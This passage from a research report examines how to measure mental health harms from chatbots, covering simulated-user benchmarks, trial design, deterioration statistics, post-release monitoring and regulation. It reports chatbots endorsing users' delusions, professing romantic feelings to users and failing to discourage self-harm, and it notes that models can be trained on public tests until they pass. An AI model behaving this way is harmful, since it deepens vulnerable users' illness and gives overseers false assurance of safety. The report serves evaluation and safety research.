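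A test based on real cases is more likely to cover harms that actually occur. But the researchers generated the simulated users' messages in advance to follow the recognised stages of each illness, so the users got worse whatever the chatbot replied. The judging model also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could detect a dangerous suggestion but not repeated reassurance.

### Results on newer models

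*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations instead of simulating users. It used 589 extracts from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. At each point where the original chatbot had replied, a newer model wrote its own reply. The conversation then continued as it had originally, so the test can't show how the person would have reacted to the new reply.

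GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, in 16% of the replies scored for them, compared with 86% in the original chats. Much of that drop comes from how the researchers selected the extracts, not from better models. They chose extracts because they contained harmful replies, and a second attempt at the same reply will often be milder. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and when the researchers ran it again, its rate was only 50%. The fair comparison is therefore between 16% and 50%, which is still a large improvement.

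Other newer models did less well. Grok 4.20 showed relationship-building behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, in 53% of the relevant replies. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27%, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some behaviours also got worse in longer conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41% of the time, up from 30%.

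*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for acute danger. It tested 33 models on 200 simulated users, some of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, at 99 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, at 96. The models differed most in how well they explored a risk, with scores from 22 to 93. Some models therefore reply kindly but don't find out how much danger the user is in. The four risks don't include delusions or mania, so these scores don't contradict the weaker results from DelusionEval.

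### What a transcript cannot show

The main objection to all these tests is that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin and colleagues, points out that two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. The psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Simulated users also can't lose sleep or withdraw from friends, so the tests can't detect those harms.

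Morrin and colleagues propose measuring people as well as text. After a short conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are, and how strongly they want to continue. They could also record how participants sleep that night and what they do afterwards, including whether they take up any help the chatbot suggested.

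A judging model may well score a chatbot as safe if it ends the conversation as soon as a user mentions suicide. But research on psychotherapy and crisis lines suggests that breaking off contact abruptly can do harm. Nobody has shown that this applies to chatbots, and more transcripts won't settle whether it does.

Simulated conversations may also be too short, since harmful ones often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Most of the simulations described here lasted no more than 20 turns. Singh and colleagues ran a single 36-turn conversation, and by the end a Grok model was calling the user "my beloved". This is weak evidence because it is only one conversation, but it fits the finding from DelusionEval that replies can get worse as the history grows. Morrin and colleagues recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations.

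Simulated users may not write like patients either. The doctors in SIM-VAIL judged 80% of the messages they rated to be plausible or genuine. The clinicians in Bentley's study were less convinced by how the users communicated, and found some of them repetitive. Some users were supposed to hide their suicidal thoughts and others to state them openly, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 37% of the time. People who only hint at suicide are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a test needs to simulate them well.

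### What a pass and a fail justify

A failed test shows that a chatbot can behave badly with a certain kind of user under a certain kind of pressure. A clinician should read the transcript to check that the simulated user was believable and that the judging model was right. If the reply was unsafe, the developer has good reason to fix it without waiting for proof of harm. The failure alone is not evidence that anyone has been harmed, and a failure rate can't be converted into a number needed to harm. The University of Oxford warns that SIM-VAIL's results don't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users deliberately provoked them.

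A pass shows only that the test did not find a failure, which may mean very little if the test was small. If a chatbot has no failures in n independent conversations, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result (at the usual 95% level) is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

SIM-VAIL ran 90 conversations with each chatbot. A chatbot with no failures in any of them could still fail in up to 3.3% of such conversations. SIM-VAIL tested each chatbot on each profile only three times, so the limit for a single profile is 63%. A developer who is especially worried about one group, such as people with mania who want support for a risky plan, needs to run many more conversations with that profile.

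Even a large test can't support conclusions about users it represents badly. *SimAI* (2026) simulated 42 vulnerable users in prolonged conversations. It acknowledges that its safety estimates depend on how realistic those users are, and recommends checking them against experts playing patients and, where ethical, real conversations.

As with Tessa, the tested system may also differ from the product on sale. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models without the instructions, filters and memory that a finished app may add, so a buyer should ask for a test of the finished app. Developers can also train a model on the scenarios in a public test until it passes. Vowels and colleagues keep their test prompts secret for this reason, although that makes it harder for others to check the work.

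Passing a large, realistic test can justify a carefully supervised trial with people, but it does not justify telling buyers that the chatbot is safe or helpful for vulnerable users.

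## Running a trial that can show harm

Even a chatbot that does well with simulated users needs a trial with real people. Researchers usually design such trials to look for benefit, comparing average scores after a few weeks, but a good average can hide a minority who got worse. To find that minority, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as getting worse, what to compare the tool with, how many people to recruit, and how to keep in touch with those who stop using it.

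### Measuring deterioration in one person

Someone who fills in the same questionnaire twice will often get two different scores, even if nothing about their condition has changed. The reliable change index, which sets the threshold for deterioration, compares a person's change in score with this measurement error:

reliable change index = change in score / (SD × √(2(1 − reliability)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. Reliability, from 0 to 1, is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − reliability), and the 2 allows for error in both scores. Error alone would produce an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

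On a questionnaire with an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.85, the smallest rise that counts is:

1.96 × 5 × √(2 × 0.15) = 5.4 points

By this standard, a person has deteriorated if their score rises by 6 points, but not if it rises by 5. If the reliability were 0.70, the threshold would be 7.6 points, so real harm can go undetected when the questionnaire is imprecise.

Even with a good questionnaire, about 2.5% of people whose condition is stable will appear to deteriorate. This happens in both arms of a trial, so it doesn't create a false difference between them, but the deterioration rate in either arm will include some people who weren't harmed. A questionnaire can also miss deterioration in people who start near the top of its scale. Someone who starts at 24 on a 27-point depression questionnaire can't rise by 5.4 points however much worse they feel, so a trial of severely ill people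 may need a measure that can still record worsening at that level.

The threshold for deterioration greatly affects the result. In the 13 trials of online self-help that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, 7.2% of all participants deteriorated by a clinically significant amount, but 30.1% got worse by some amount. Other researchers count any rise in symptoms large enough for a patient to notice, or any rise of at least 30%. Each rule is defensible, but researchers should choose one before they see the data so that they can't pick whichever makes the tool look safest.

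### Harm that a symptom score misses

*USleep*, a trial of audio features in a sleep app, also used a threshold of 5.4 points. Only 10 of the 408 people who completed the follow-up had deteriorated. But 12 people reported lasting negative effects in their own words, including two kinds that a sleep score may miss. Some had come to rely on the app to fall asleep when they didn't need it, and some woke up thinking about what they had heard.

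Researchers can ask about such things directly with a questionnaire on negative effects. The Negative Effects Questionnaire, for example, lists problems such as poorer sleep, more stress and dependence on the treatment. For each one, people say whether they had it, how badly it affected them, and whether they think the treatment or something else caused it. These prompts can bring out complaints that people wouldn't volunteer. The review *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* mentions a study in which 22.6% of participants felt that the programme did not take them or their problems seriously, and 8.1% felt dependent on it.

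People can't always tell what caused a problem, so the control group should answer the same questions as the treated group, except those that only make sense for users. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, another review, includes a trial in which 25.8% of the treated group and 24.6% of the control group reported negative effects. Without the control group's answers, the treated group's rate would look alarming.

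Trials also record adverse events, which are any harmful occurrences, whether or not the tool caused them. An event is serious if, for instance, it leads to death, disability or a hospital stay. Usually an investigator then judges whether the event was related to the treatment, which can be very hard. In a trial of an app to prevent relapse in psychosis, one participant went into hospital with a physical complaint, which they attributed to feeling overwhelmed by installing the app. The researchers recorded this as a serious event related to the app, but they couldn't know whether the person would have fallen ill anyway.

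Medical definitions can also leave out psychological harm. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* lists three kinds that a trial of a mental health tool should consider: worse symptoms, new symptoms, and a failure to improve that may have kept someone from effective treatment. Researchers don't always count these harms. Seven studies in *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* reported no adverse events, but symptoms had worsened in one of them, and in another a sleep treatment had led to a sustained increase in mania.

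Trial staff still need to judge each event individually, because the person affected may need help that day. To find out whether the tool does harm, it is better to record every event in both arms, whatever its apparent cause, and compare the rates.

### Choosing the control arm

In a pilot with no comparison group, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a mental health chatbot. A pilot like this can show whether people are willing to use a chatbot, but if some of them get worse, it can't show whether the chatbot contributed. In trials with a control arm, the choice of comparison determines which harms the researchers can detect.

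| Control arm | What more deterioration with the tool would mean | Harm the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | The tool is worse than waiting for it | Harm no greater than the harm of waiting; loss of a better treatment |
| Usual care | Adding the tool to ordinary care makes things worse | Loss of a better treatment that few people ordinarily get |
| Sham app | The supposed active ingredient does harm | Harm from features that both apps share |
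| Chatbot that avoids emotional subjects | Emotional conversation does harm | Harm from talking to any chatbot |

Waiting lists are popular as control groups because they are cheap and everyone eventually gets the tool. But people who have been promised an app next month may put off looking for other help, and some may feel let down. Suppose 5% of people would get worse if offered nothing, 8% get worse on the waiting list, and 8% get worse with the app. The trial would show no difference between the groups, even though the app had made 3 in every 100 people worse.

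Comparing the tool with usual care avoids most of this problem if people in the control arm don't know they are missing anything. This comparison also matters most to a health service, which has to decide whether to add the tool to what it already provides. But it can't show which part of the tool caused the harm, because the tool differs from usual care in many ways.

A sham app looks and feels like the real one but lacks the part meant to help. People in both arms get similar attention and have similar expectations, so a difference in outcomes is easier to explain. But the sham may be harmful too. If a sleep app and its sham version both have users report every morning how they slept, both may encourage the monitoring that keeps insomnia going. If 10% of people got worse in both arms, the real app would look harmless, but a third arm with no app, in which only 6% got worse, would reveal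 the problem.

Two trials described earlier used, as a sham, a chatbot that stuck to neutral topics: political debate in one and hobbies in the other. Neither trial had a randomised group without a chatbot.

A developer can test whether generative AI adds risk by comparing it with scripted replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* did this with two versions of the chatbot Woebot. At the end, 66% of the people with the generative version and 34% of those with the scripted version correctly identified which one they had. If everyone had to choose between the two, about two thirds of each group guessed that they had the generative version, so they probably couldn't tell. This matters when a trial asks people how they feel, because someone who knows they have the experimental AI may be quicker to praise or blame it. A review of the generated text found no failures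 of the safeguards that the researchers had set in advance, but the comparison can't reveal harm common to both versions.

For most tools, the most informative design has three arms: the tool, a sham or simpler version, and usual care. It needs about 50% more people than a two-arm trial, which already needs many.

### How many people it takes

Suppose that 7% of the control arm deteriorate and that the tool raises this to 10%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The number of people they need in each arm is then approximately:

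(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93] / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. All 1,350 people per arm have to complete the trial, so if 30% are likely to drop out, the researchers should recruit about 1,930 per arm. A larger effect takes far fewer people to detect, only about 300 per arm for a doubling from 7% to 14%. But even a doubling is hard to detect when the harm is rare, and a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per arm. Recruiting people at higher risk therefore helps, and they are often the ones a developer should worry about most.

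Trials of apps are usually much smaller than this, and researchers sometimes read too much into finding no difference. *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions* tested three brief programmes for working adults. On a stress questionnaire, 8 people (8.9%) deteriorated with one programme, compared with 4 (4.3%) in the control arm. The researchers described deterioration rates as largely equivalent across the arms and saw no sign that the programmes caused deterioration. But with about 90 people in each arm, the trial was too small to show that the rates were equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two rates runs from roughly 3 fewer cases per 100 to 12 more, so the programme could have doubled the rate or done nothing. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the difference, since 8.9% was the highest of many rates for the period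 when people had the programmes, and another programme had a rate of 1.1% on the same questionnaire.

*Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial for socially anxious students, handles the same uncertainty better. Three months after treatment, deterioration was 9.4 percentage points less common with digital self-help than on the waiting list, but the interval ran from 21.2 points less common to 2.4 points more common. The researchers said this was not clear evidence of protection.

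A developer who wants to claim that a tool is safe should first state the largest increase in deterioration they would accept, such as 3 more people in 100. The claim is justified only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit. If the true deterioration rate is 7% in both arms, the trial needs about 1,100 people per arm for 80% power.

Sometimes a trial records no cases at all of a serious harm. In that case the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If nobody out of n users came to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is a shortcut for the formula used earlier for simulated conversations that all passed. With 106 users and no events:

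3 / 106 ≈ 2.8%

A product with a million users would harm 28,000 of them if the rate of harm were 2.8%. The true rate may be zero, but a trial of this size can't distinguish zero from 2.8%.

### Following up the people who quit

People whom an app makes worse have a good reason to delete it, and if they also stop answering questionnaires, the trial loses the data that would show the harm. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports a trial with more than 1,000 people in which data on adverse events were available for only 40% of the app arm and 59% of the control arm. Among the people with data, depression worsened in 9% with the app and 10% without it.

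This looks reassuring, but 312 app users are missing. If 15% of them had deteriorated, the rate for the whole app arm would be:

(19 + 0.15 × 312) / 523 = 12.6%

That is above the control rate of 10%, assuming the missing controls did about as well as the others. Nobody knows whether the missing users got worse. Some may have stopped because they felt better or were bored.

Counting every missing participant as having deteriorated shows how much missing data can affect a trial's result. The review of programmes for children and adolescents describes a small trial in which nobody who finished, in either arm, had deteriorated significantly. When missing participants were counted as having deteriorated, the rate rose to 11% (four people) in the treated group and stayed at zero among the controls. The true figure was probably somewhere in between, but whether the programme looked harmless depended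 on how those four people were counted.

The opposite mistake is to use dropout itself as the measure of harm. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* reviewed 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly recorded their mood. Fifteen reported adverse events, by counting the people who left. This missed anyone who felt worse but stayed, perhaps believing the monitoring must be good for them. Only three of the 77 studies used a validated measure of adverse events.

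To avoid both mistakes, researchers should treat giving up the app and leaving the trial as separate events. They can pay people for answering the follow-up questions whether or not they still use the app, and send those who stop responding a much shorter survey that asks why. They should then analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, because removing people who barely used the app would also remove those who tried it, felt worse and gave up. With permission, researchers can use hospital and death records to follow people who don't answer any questions.

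### What published trials report

Many researchers don't report harm at all. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events, often in too little detail to judge the risk. Across 13 groups of app users with suitable data, 6.7% of users deteriorated (confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

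The comparison with control groups is more encouraging. The odds of deterioration were 0.79 times as high with an app as without one, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.01. If 8% of a control group deteriorated, that would mean 6.4% of app users did, with an interval from 5.1% to 8.1%. The kinds of app in these trials therefore seem unlikely to cause a large average increase in deterioration. However, this result depends on the minority of trials that reported deterioration, and researchers who look for harm may also be more careful to prevent it. The search ended in May 2024, before most trials of generative chatbots.

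Those newer trials still reveal little about how often people deteriorate, because most did not report it well enough to count. A review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, found a small average improvement in depression (effect size 0.21), but the interval included zero when the reviewers used a stricter method to combine the trials. The effect on anxiety was smaller (0.14) and not statistically significant. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, few followed people for more than three months, and safety reporting was minimal.

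A lack of adverse event reports can be mistaken for evidence of safety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative review, notes that no study reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, but also that many studies did not report adverse events at all.

### Therabot

The Therabot trial shows how much a good small trial can and can't reveal about harm. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot (106) or to a waiting list (104). The participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for four more.

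National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, scores on the 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. A fall of 5 points is clinically meaningful. The effect sizes for anxiety (0.84) and weight concerns (0.82) were large, although their intervals were wide. Only seven people withdrew or were lost to follow-up, so dropout can't explain much of these results.

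The published summary figures also allow a rough check for harm. If Therabot had helped most people and badly harmed some, changes in its users' scores should have varied more than changes in the control arm. The standard deviations were almost the same, at 6.1 and 6.0 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 3% of Therabot users and 10% of the waiting list would have got worse by 5 points or more. But if one user in 20 had ended up 10 points behind the rest, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 6.4, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from 6.0. A trial with 105 people per arm would also have only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 7% to 10%.

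Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, and, as with Tessa, the results may not apply to a version that works differently. The interventions do not show that Therabot harmed anyone, since people with depression often have suicidal thoughts.

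At least one later account omits this detail. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites the trial as having "noted no adverse events" and uses it as support for the safety of similar chatbots. A buyer would want to know about 28 interventions among 106 users, however the trial formally defined an adverse event.

### A year without a detectable effect

A longer trial with a better control arm found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in JAMA Network Open. Researchers recruited 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative AI chatbot about maternal health, and the other half received a children's book every month, which gave them some attention too.

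After a year, anxiety was 0.10 points higher in the chatbot group on a 21-point scale (interval −0.77 to 0.96), and depression was 0.23 points lower on a 27-point scale (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals rule out an average worsening of more than about 1 point in anxiety or 0.6 in depression. A few people could still have been harmed, but *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that moderate to severe symptoms were also about equally common in the two groups.

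The chatbot may not have been a fair test of AI support for distress. *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, a trial registry entry that matches the study's participants and control arm, describes a chatbot called Rosie that answers health questions. Getting an answer about vaccinations is unlikely to make someone less depressed.

Two other findings could mislead. People who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety, but this could be because anxious parents had more questions. Among people who were pregnant when they joined, those with the chatbot reported more complications. This was one of many secondary results, and it disappeared when the researchers analysed the whole year's data together. It is weak evidence of harm, but worth checking in another trial.

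### A trial that did find harm

The clearest example of a digital programme failing the people it was meant to protect comes from a trial that did not involve AI. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of preventing self-harm among adult patients in four American health systems. All had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. Between 2015 and 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 18,882 patients to three groups.

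One group continued with usual care. Another was offered care management, in which a clinician regularly messaged patients to assess their risk and helped arrange care. The third was offered an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves. Videos and exercises taught patients to observe their surroundings and their painful emotions without judging them, to act against the urges those emotions bring, and to slow their breathing. A human coach messaged them to encourage practice. Both programmes lasted up to a year and supplemented any other treatment.

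Over 18 months, 206 people in the skills group, 172 in care management and 162 in usual care harmed themselves, some fatally. The risk in the skills group was 29% higher than in usual care, with a confidence interval from 2% to 64%. The risk in care management was 7% higher than in usual care, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) gives the 18-month risks as 3.9% for skills training and 3.1% for usual care. These percentages allow for people who left their health plan early. They imply a number needed to harm of about 125:

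1 / (0.039 − 0.031) = 125

The lower end of the interval is close to no effect, so the true increase may be small. The estimate for severe self-harm, which led to hospital or death, was similar (34% higher), but it was based on fewer events and its interval included no difference. More complete recording seems unlikely to explain the result. If the programme had led patients to see doctors more often, more of their self-harm could have been recorded, but The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* reports that the groups used other mental health services about equally.

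Most of the features that made the harm visible were in place before the trial began. They appear in its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016).

- The researchers randomised every eligible patient before asking for consent, and then asked only those offered a programme whether they wanted it. A trial of volunteers would have left out many of the people a health system would actually contact.
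- They planned for 6,500 people per arm. With 105 per arm, as in the Therabot trial, they would have expected about four cases of self-harm in the skills group and three in usual care.
- They took the outcomes from medical records, insurance claims and death certificates. People who abandoned the course after a week still counted, as did those who never opened it.
- They compared everyone offered a programme with everyone in usual care. Only 39% of the skills group took part actively, so an analysis limited to them would have compared people who chose to join with people who had no choice.
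- They had a usual-care arm. If they had compared only the two programmes, care management would have looked like the better choice, and a health system might have adopted it although it did not reduce self-harm.

The protocol also explains why the researchers didn't try to judge each case separately. They expected several hundred suicide attempts with or without the intervention, and reading about one attempt could not show what caused it. In the skills group, 206 people harmed themselves. At the usual-care rate, about 163 would have done so anyway, so roughly 43 cases were extra, and nobody could have identified which ones.

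Starting a year after enrolment began, a statistician compared the groups three times a year, looking only for harm, and reported to an independent board. The researchers saw no reason to stop early for benefit, because stopping would have returned everyone to usual care.

Researchers could not tell from the trial why the skills course might have done damage. The risk was highest among people who started a programme and gave it up within three months, and lowest among those who declined it. Simon and colleagues suggest that the limited help may have disappointed some people and left them more disheartened. This is plausible for someone who finally asks for help and is sent a breathing video. But people chose whether to stay, and those who were already getting worse may have been more likely to join and then quit. Researchers would need to randomise what happens when a patient stops taking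 part to separate these explanations, for example by having a clinician phone half of these patients while the rest receive another automatic reminder.

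## Watching for harm after release

A trial can only find harm that happens to its participants while it lasts. Suppose a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including even one case:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a million people then used the chatbot, about 100 of them would have an episode. Trials also tend to miss harm that develops slowly, because few trials of generative AI follow people for more than three months. Many trials also exclude the people most at risk, who can download the product once it is released.

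### Where signs of harm turn up

Reports from users and their families are often the first sign of a new kind of harm. For example, an outsider's screenshots led to Tessa's suspension, and the 185 reports to the support group described problems that few researchers had studied. But nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. Someone in a manic episode, for instance, is unlikely to report a chatbot for praising their plans.

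Health records, which the Aarhus researchers searched, contain diagnoses by clinicians who have no stake in the product. They also cover people who would never complain. But the records omit anyone who doesn't seek care, and they usually mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up. Hospitals could reduce this second problem by asking every psychiatric patient about chatbot use. If they asked only patients with delusions, chatbots would seem linked to delusions whether or not they were.

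Regulators keep databases of reports about medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. These reports can reveal a recurring fault, but they may be incomplete or wrong about the cause. They also reveal little about products whose makers don't treat them as medical devices, including nearly all chatbots.

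Companies' conversation logs are much larger than any of these sources and show what the chatbot wrote. They don't show whether the user slept that night, lost a job or went into hospital, and a user who stops logging in may have recovered or died. Reading the logs is also a huge task. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

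Outsiders can rarely check what a company finds in its logs. In a spring 2026 pilot, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of how people use Claude, using an Anthropic tool meant to protect users' privacy. *Enabling independent research* says Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The studies still depended on Anthropic's permission and its tool.

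The most informative source would be transcripts donated by users who also let researchers link the chats to their health records. Researchers could then check whether a delusion appeared before or after the chatbot first agreed with it, and compare people with similar histories who got different replies. Everyone whose chats DelusionEval used had come to harm, so there was nobody to compare them with. A linked study would need to recruit people before anyone knew whether they would come to harm. Even then, volunteers may differ from other users, and people may delete the conversations that matter most.

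### The denominator problem

A count of harmed people becomes a rate only when someone divides it by the number of people who could have been harmed:

rate = people harmed / people exposed

Both the number of people harmed and the number at risk are uncertain. Suppose a company receives 100 credible reports that its chatbot made someone's OCD worse. That would be 0.01% of a million registered users, 0.05% of 200,000 monthly users, or 2% of 5,000 monthly users with OCD. The last figure is the most relevant for someone who has the condition. If only one affected person in ten sends a report, the true rate in that group is 20%.

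Changes in the number of reports over time can mislead too. If reports rise from 40 to 60 a month while the number of users doubles from one million to two million, the monthly rate has fallen from 40 to 30 per million users. News coverage can also raise the number of reports without any change in the product.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious trouble. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, writes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. By September 2026 the number had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column of this table assumes that the shares have stayed the same, which nobody outside the company can check.

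| Possible sign in a given week | Share of active users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods develop, so a lower figure next year wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer people were in trouble.

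Some of the people in the table are false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that to catch a useful share of rare cases, its system has to flag some conversations wrongly. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else:

(0.80 × 0.05%) + 0.03% = 0.07%

This matches the published figure, but in this example 240,000 of the 560,000 flagged users show no real signs, and the system misses another 80,000 who do.

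Even a perfect count would not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because it would include people who would have been just as ill without it. In American government surveys, roughly one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. OpenAI could have published the same 0.07% whether ChatGPT had caused 5% of the cases in the first row, which would be 28,000 people, or had caused none, or had even prevented some. The count also leaves out people who were harmed in ways their messages don't show.

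A weekly share is also not enough to work out how many people are affected over a year. With 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to 29 million, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer rates for users. The closest later figures from another laboratory concern Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations it examined, and evidence that such distortion had actually occurred in 0.048%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distortion.

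These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's shares of users. If every user had 20 conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could come from 0.076% of users having only conversations like this, or from as many as 1.5% of users having one each. The figure for actual distortion comes closer to measuring harm than OpenAI's rates do, but it relies on what users wrote in the conversation and doesn't show what happened to them afterwards.

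### What the wider research can say about rates

Published research doesn't fill the gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, August 2026) covers 119 papers and lists 22 types of risk and harm, from sycophancy to the sudden loss of a chatbot that someone depends on. That list comes entirely from 32 papers of theory and opinion. Diel and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how much they affect users.

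The other papers are less useful than their number suggests. Of the 29 on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages and only two examined patients' conversations with a chatbot. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were conceptual. The largest group, 36 papers on dependence on AI, consisted mostly of one-off surveys. One of the few studies to follow people over time tracked 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

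The review covered only harms, so it can't be used to weigh risks against benefits. Its raters agreed only moderately on which papers to include (kappa 0.44), mainly because it was unclear how much discussion of harm a paper needed.

### Who has to report or act

In most places, the duty to report harm depends on whether a product is a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. An app sold to treat depression is a device, but one that offers "support for life's ups and downs" may not be, even if the same people use it for the same reasons.

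In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The chair excluded general-purpose tools, and the committee mostly considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe for depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought that monitoring after release should track the same kinds of evidence over time as the trials before release, including symptoms. They also wanted makers to guard against a product drifting from its intended use.

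The FDA has not yet turned this advice into rules. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. The paper's ideas for monitoring include repeating standard tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of output (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that some of this may need new legal powers, and that the FDA has been reluctant to make that trade in the past.

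The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is not even draft guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper doesn't say which functions count as devices, and that formal policy may be months or years away. As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots qualify for faster review, but qualifying does not guarantee approval.

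Some American states have acted without waiting for the FDA. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, and its definition is broad enough that it may include some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users in crisis to help. Users injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number will be hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in danger and when a chatbot gets better at detecting them.

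Illinois took a different approach in August 2025, banning companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions. The law doesn't cover self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it may not apply to a chatbot that makes no such claim, even if people use it as a therapist.

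British and EU device rules also depend on the maker's intended purpose. Once a product counts as a device, its manufacturer must monitor it and report serious incidents to the regulator, usually within 15 days and within 10 if someone has died. Under the preamble to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, general-purpose software and lifestyle and wellbeing software are not medical devices. In Britain, anyone can report a problem with a device through the Yellow Card scheme, but the company behind a general chatbot has no equivalent duty to report a user's psychosis.

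### Should general chatbots be medical devices?

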